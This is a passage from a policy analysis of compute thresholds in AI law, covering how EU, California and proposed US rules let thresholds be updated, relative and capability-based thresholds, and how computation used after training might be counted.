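### Who can move a threshold, and how quickly

The existing procedures for changing a threshold differ in speed and in which direction they allow it to move. The last column shows how much training efficiency would improve during each procedure's delay if it improved sixfold a year.

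| Threshold | Who can change it | Direction | Improvement during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend to six | Up or down | 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold |
| EU, 10^23 | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Up or down | No fixed delay |
| California, 10^26 | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Up or down | About sixfold, if a new law takes a year |
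| FRONTIER Act, July text, 10^26 | A Commerce Department official, who must review it at least every two years | Up only | Up to 36-fold between reviews |

The EU has the fastest procedure for changing a binding threshold, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to using it. Any change is politically difficult, because raising the threshold frees some companies from safety duties and lowering it imposes those duties on companies that have planned without them. A power to update the law is therefore more useful with a deadline, or with a requirement to publish reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged.

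Under California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models by regulation from 2027. If the agency had failed to do so in time, the figures in the statute would have stayed in force. That is a sensible way to deal with a slow agency, because companies would always have known which rule applied.

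California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53, but it may be willing to act itself, since the state is already reconsidering the duties in its AI laws. In November 2026, the Governor announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

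The Anthropic draft would make the rules harder to update. Hashim notes that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that it would override state laws, so states could not fill the gap. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. If Congress took two years to act, a compute threshold could end up 36 times too high for the capability it was meant to catch.

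### Relative thresholds and measures of capability

A relative threshold adjusts without any decision by legislators and keeps the number of newly covered models fairly steady, so it suits a regulator with a small staff. However, it rises as the largest runs grow, while the compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability falls. Suppose the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assume for AI computation as a whole, while training efficiency improves sixfold. A capability that needs exactly the threshold amount of compute today would need only about 1/25 of the threshold a year later.

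The regulator also needs to know the size of the largest run. If it relied on outside estimates that were twice the true figure, the threshold would be twice as high as intended. Kaplan's remark that estimates for Claude were typically too high suggests this is a real risk. Developers would have to report their largest runs confidentially, and the regulator would have to announce the new threshold before developers planned their next runs. Even then, a single very large run by one company would raise the threshold for all the others.

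The alternative is to measure capability directly. Pachocki proposed prediction error as the measure, but Kaplan argues that developers could easily game a limit on it and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores reflects reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. As a legal test, however, it would depend on the choice of benchmarks and on how testers run them, and a single number can hide a dangerous speciality. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than its overall score predicted.

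A capability scale would be more useful for adjusting compute thresholds than for replacing them. Suppose legislators choose 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. Each year, the regulator could look for the smallest training run that produced an equally capable model and move the threshold to just below it. Developers would still have a number they could check before training, and the regulator would not have to guess the rate of progress. But the regulator would need records of smaller models, which is another reason to have a reporting tier below the main threshold.

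The regulator could use the same scale to decide when to hold an extra review. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. They also got false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so the signal would justify asking questions but not automatically changing anyone's duties.

### One formula or separate decisions?

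A law could move all of its thresholds by the same proportion each year, which would be simple and would preserve the ratios between tiers. This works well if the thresholds depend on one another, as in MIRI's draft treaty, where monitoring starts at a hundredth of the ceiling. If the coalition lowered the ceiling to 10^23 FLOP, it would make sense to lower the monitoring threshold to 10^21.

Most thresholds do not have that relationship. In the EU, better methods might justify lowering the threshold for general-purpose models, because a developer could make a versatile model with less compute. Larger training runs might justify raising the threshold for the most advanced models. A single formula for both would move at least one of them the wrong way.

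Efficiency may also improve at different rates at different scales. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this, but they note that compute requirements might fall faster around 10^25 operations than around 10^21. Suppose they fall sixfold a year near the upper threshold and threefold a year near the lower one. After two years, the upper threshold would need to fall by a factor of 36 to keep covering models of the same capability, but the lower one only by a factor of nine. Applying the higher rate to both would set the lower threshold four times too low and needlessly cover many ordinary models.

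It is therefore better for the regulator to make separate decisions about thresholds with different purposes, though it can make them in one review using the same data. Sharing the data limits the extra work, since collecting reliable figures on compute and capability is likely to take the most effort. A company-size condition needs its own adjustment, because it is affected by inflation and investment, which have little to do with algorithmic efficiency.

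California's SB 27 would give officials much more discretion. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill in *RTFB*, explains that it could lead to limits on the speed of progress and even absolute limits on capability, which the government would adjust over time. Officials who set such limits would be deciding how fast the industry may advance as well as adjusting for more efficient training, so they would need much stronger evidence and clearer instructions from the legislature.

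### Computation after training

Like better training methods, using more computation to answer lets a model do more without more training compute. *Beyond Training* suggested that this can make up for a hundredfold difference in training compute. If so, a model could perform like one two tiers higher, but only for users willing to pay for the extra computation. Adding more training thresholds would not fix this problem, since the model's training compute is the same for every user.

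Legislators could set a separate threshold for the computation used to run a model, but they would have to choose what to count. A threshold based on total use would mostly measure a model's popularity. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so Tern, with 400 billion parameters, uses 8 × 10^11 operations for each token and 8 × 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it gives ten million such answers a day, it uses about 2.9 × 10^24 operations a year. Suppose one customer also uses Tern to work on a cyberattack, with 1,000 attempts of a million tokens each. That takes 8 × 10^20 operations, a tenth of a single day's ordinary traffic.

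A threshold for each task or customer would track the risk more closely, but it would be hard to enforce. A customer could split the work among several accounts, and anyone with a downloaded open model could run it on private hardware. Cloud companies cannot always tell whether a customer is using their chips to attack a network or design a bridge, though they could still check who their largest customers are.

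Counting is more practical inside an AI company, where the developer controls the model and the hardware. If SB 27's cap on computing power for research covers the computation existing models use to do research, it is in effect a threshold for computation after training. The developer would need records that separate research from customer use, and officials would have to check them, but officials would be overseeing a small number of companies instead of millions of users.

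For other models, it is better to account for computation in use when testing them. A law could require developers to give a model a generous amount of computation for each task and report how its score changes as that amount increases. If Tern solved 5% of a set of hacking problems with 10,000 tokens per problem, 20% with 100,000 and 45% with a million, the regulator would know that even 45% probably understated what a determined user could achieve.
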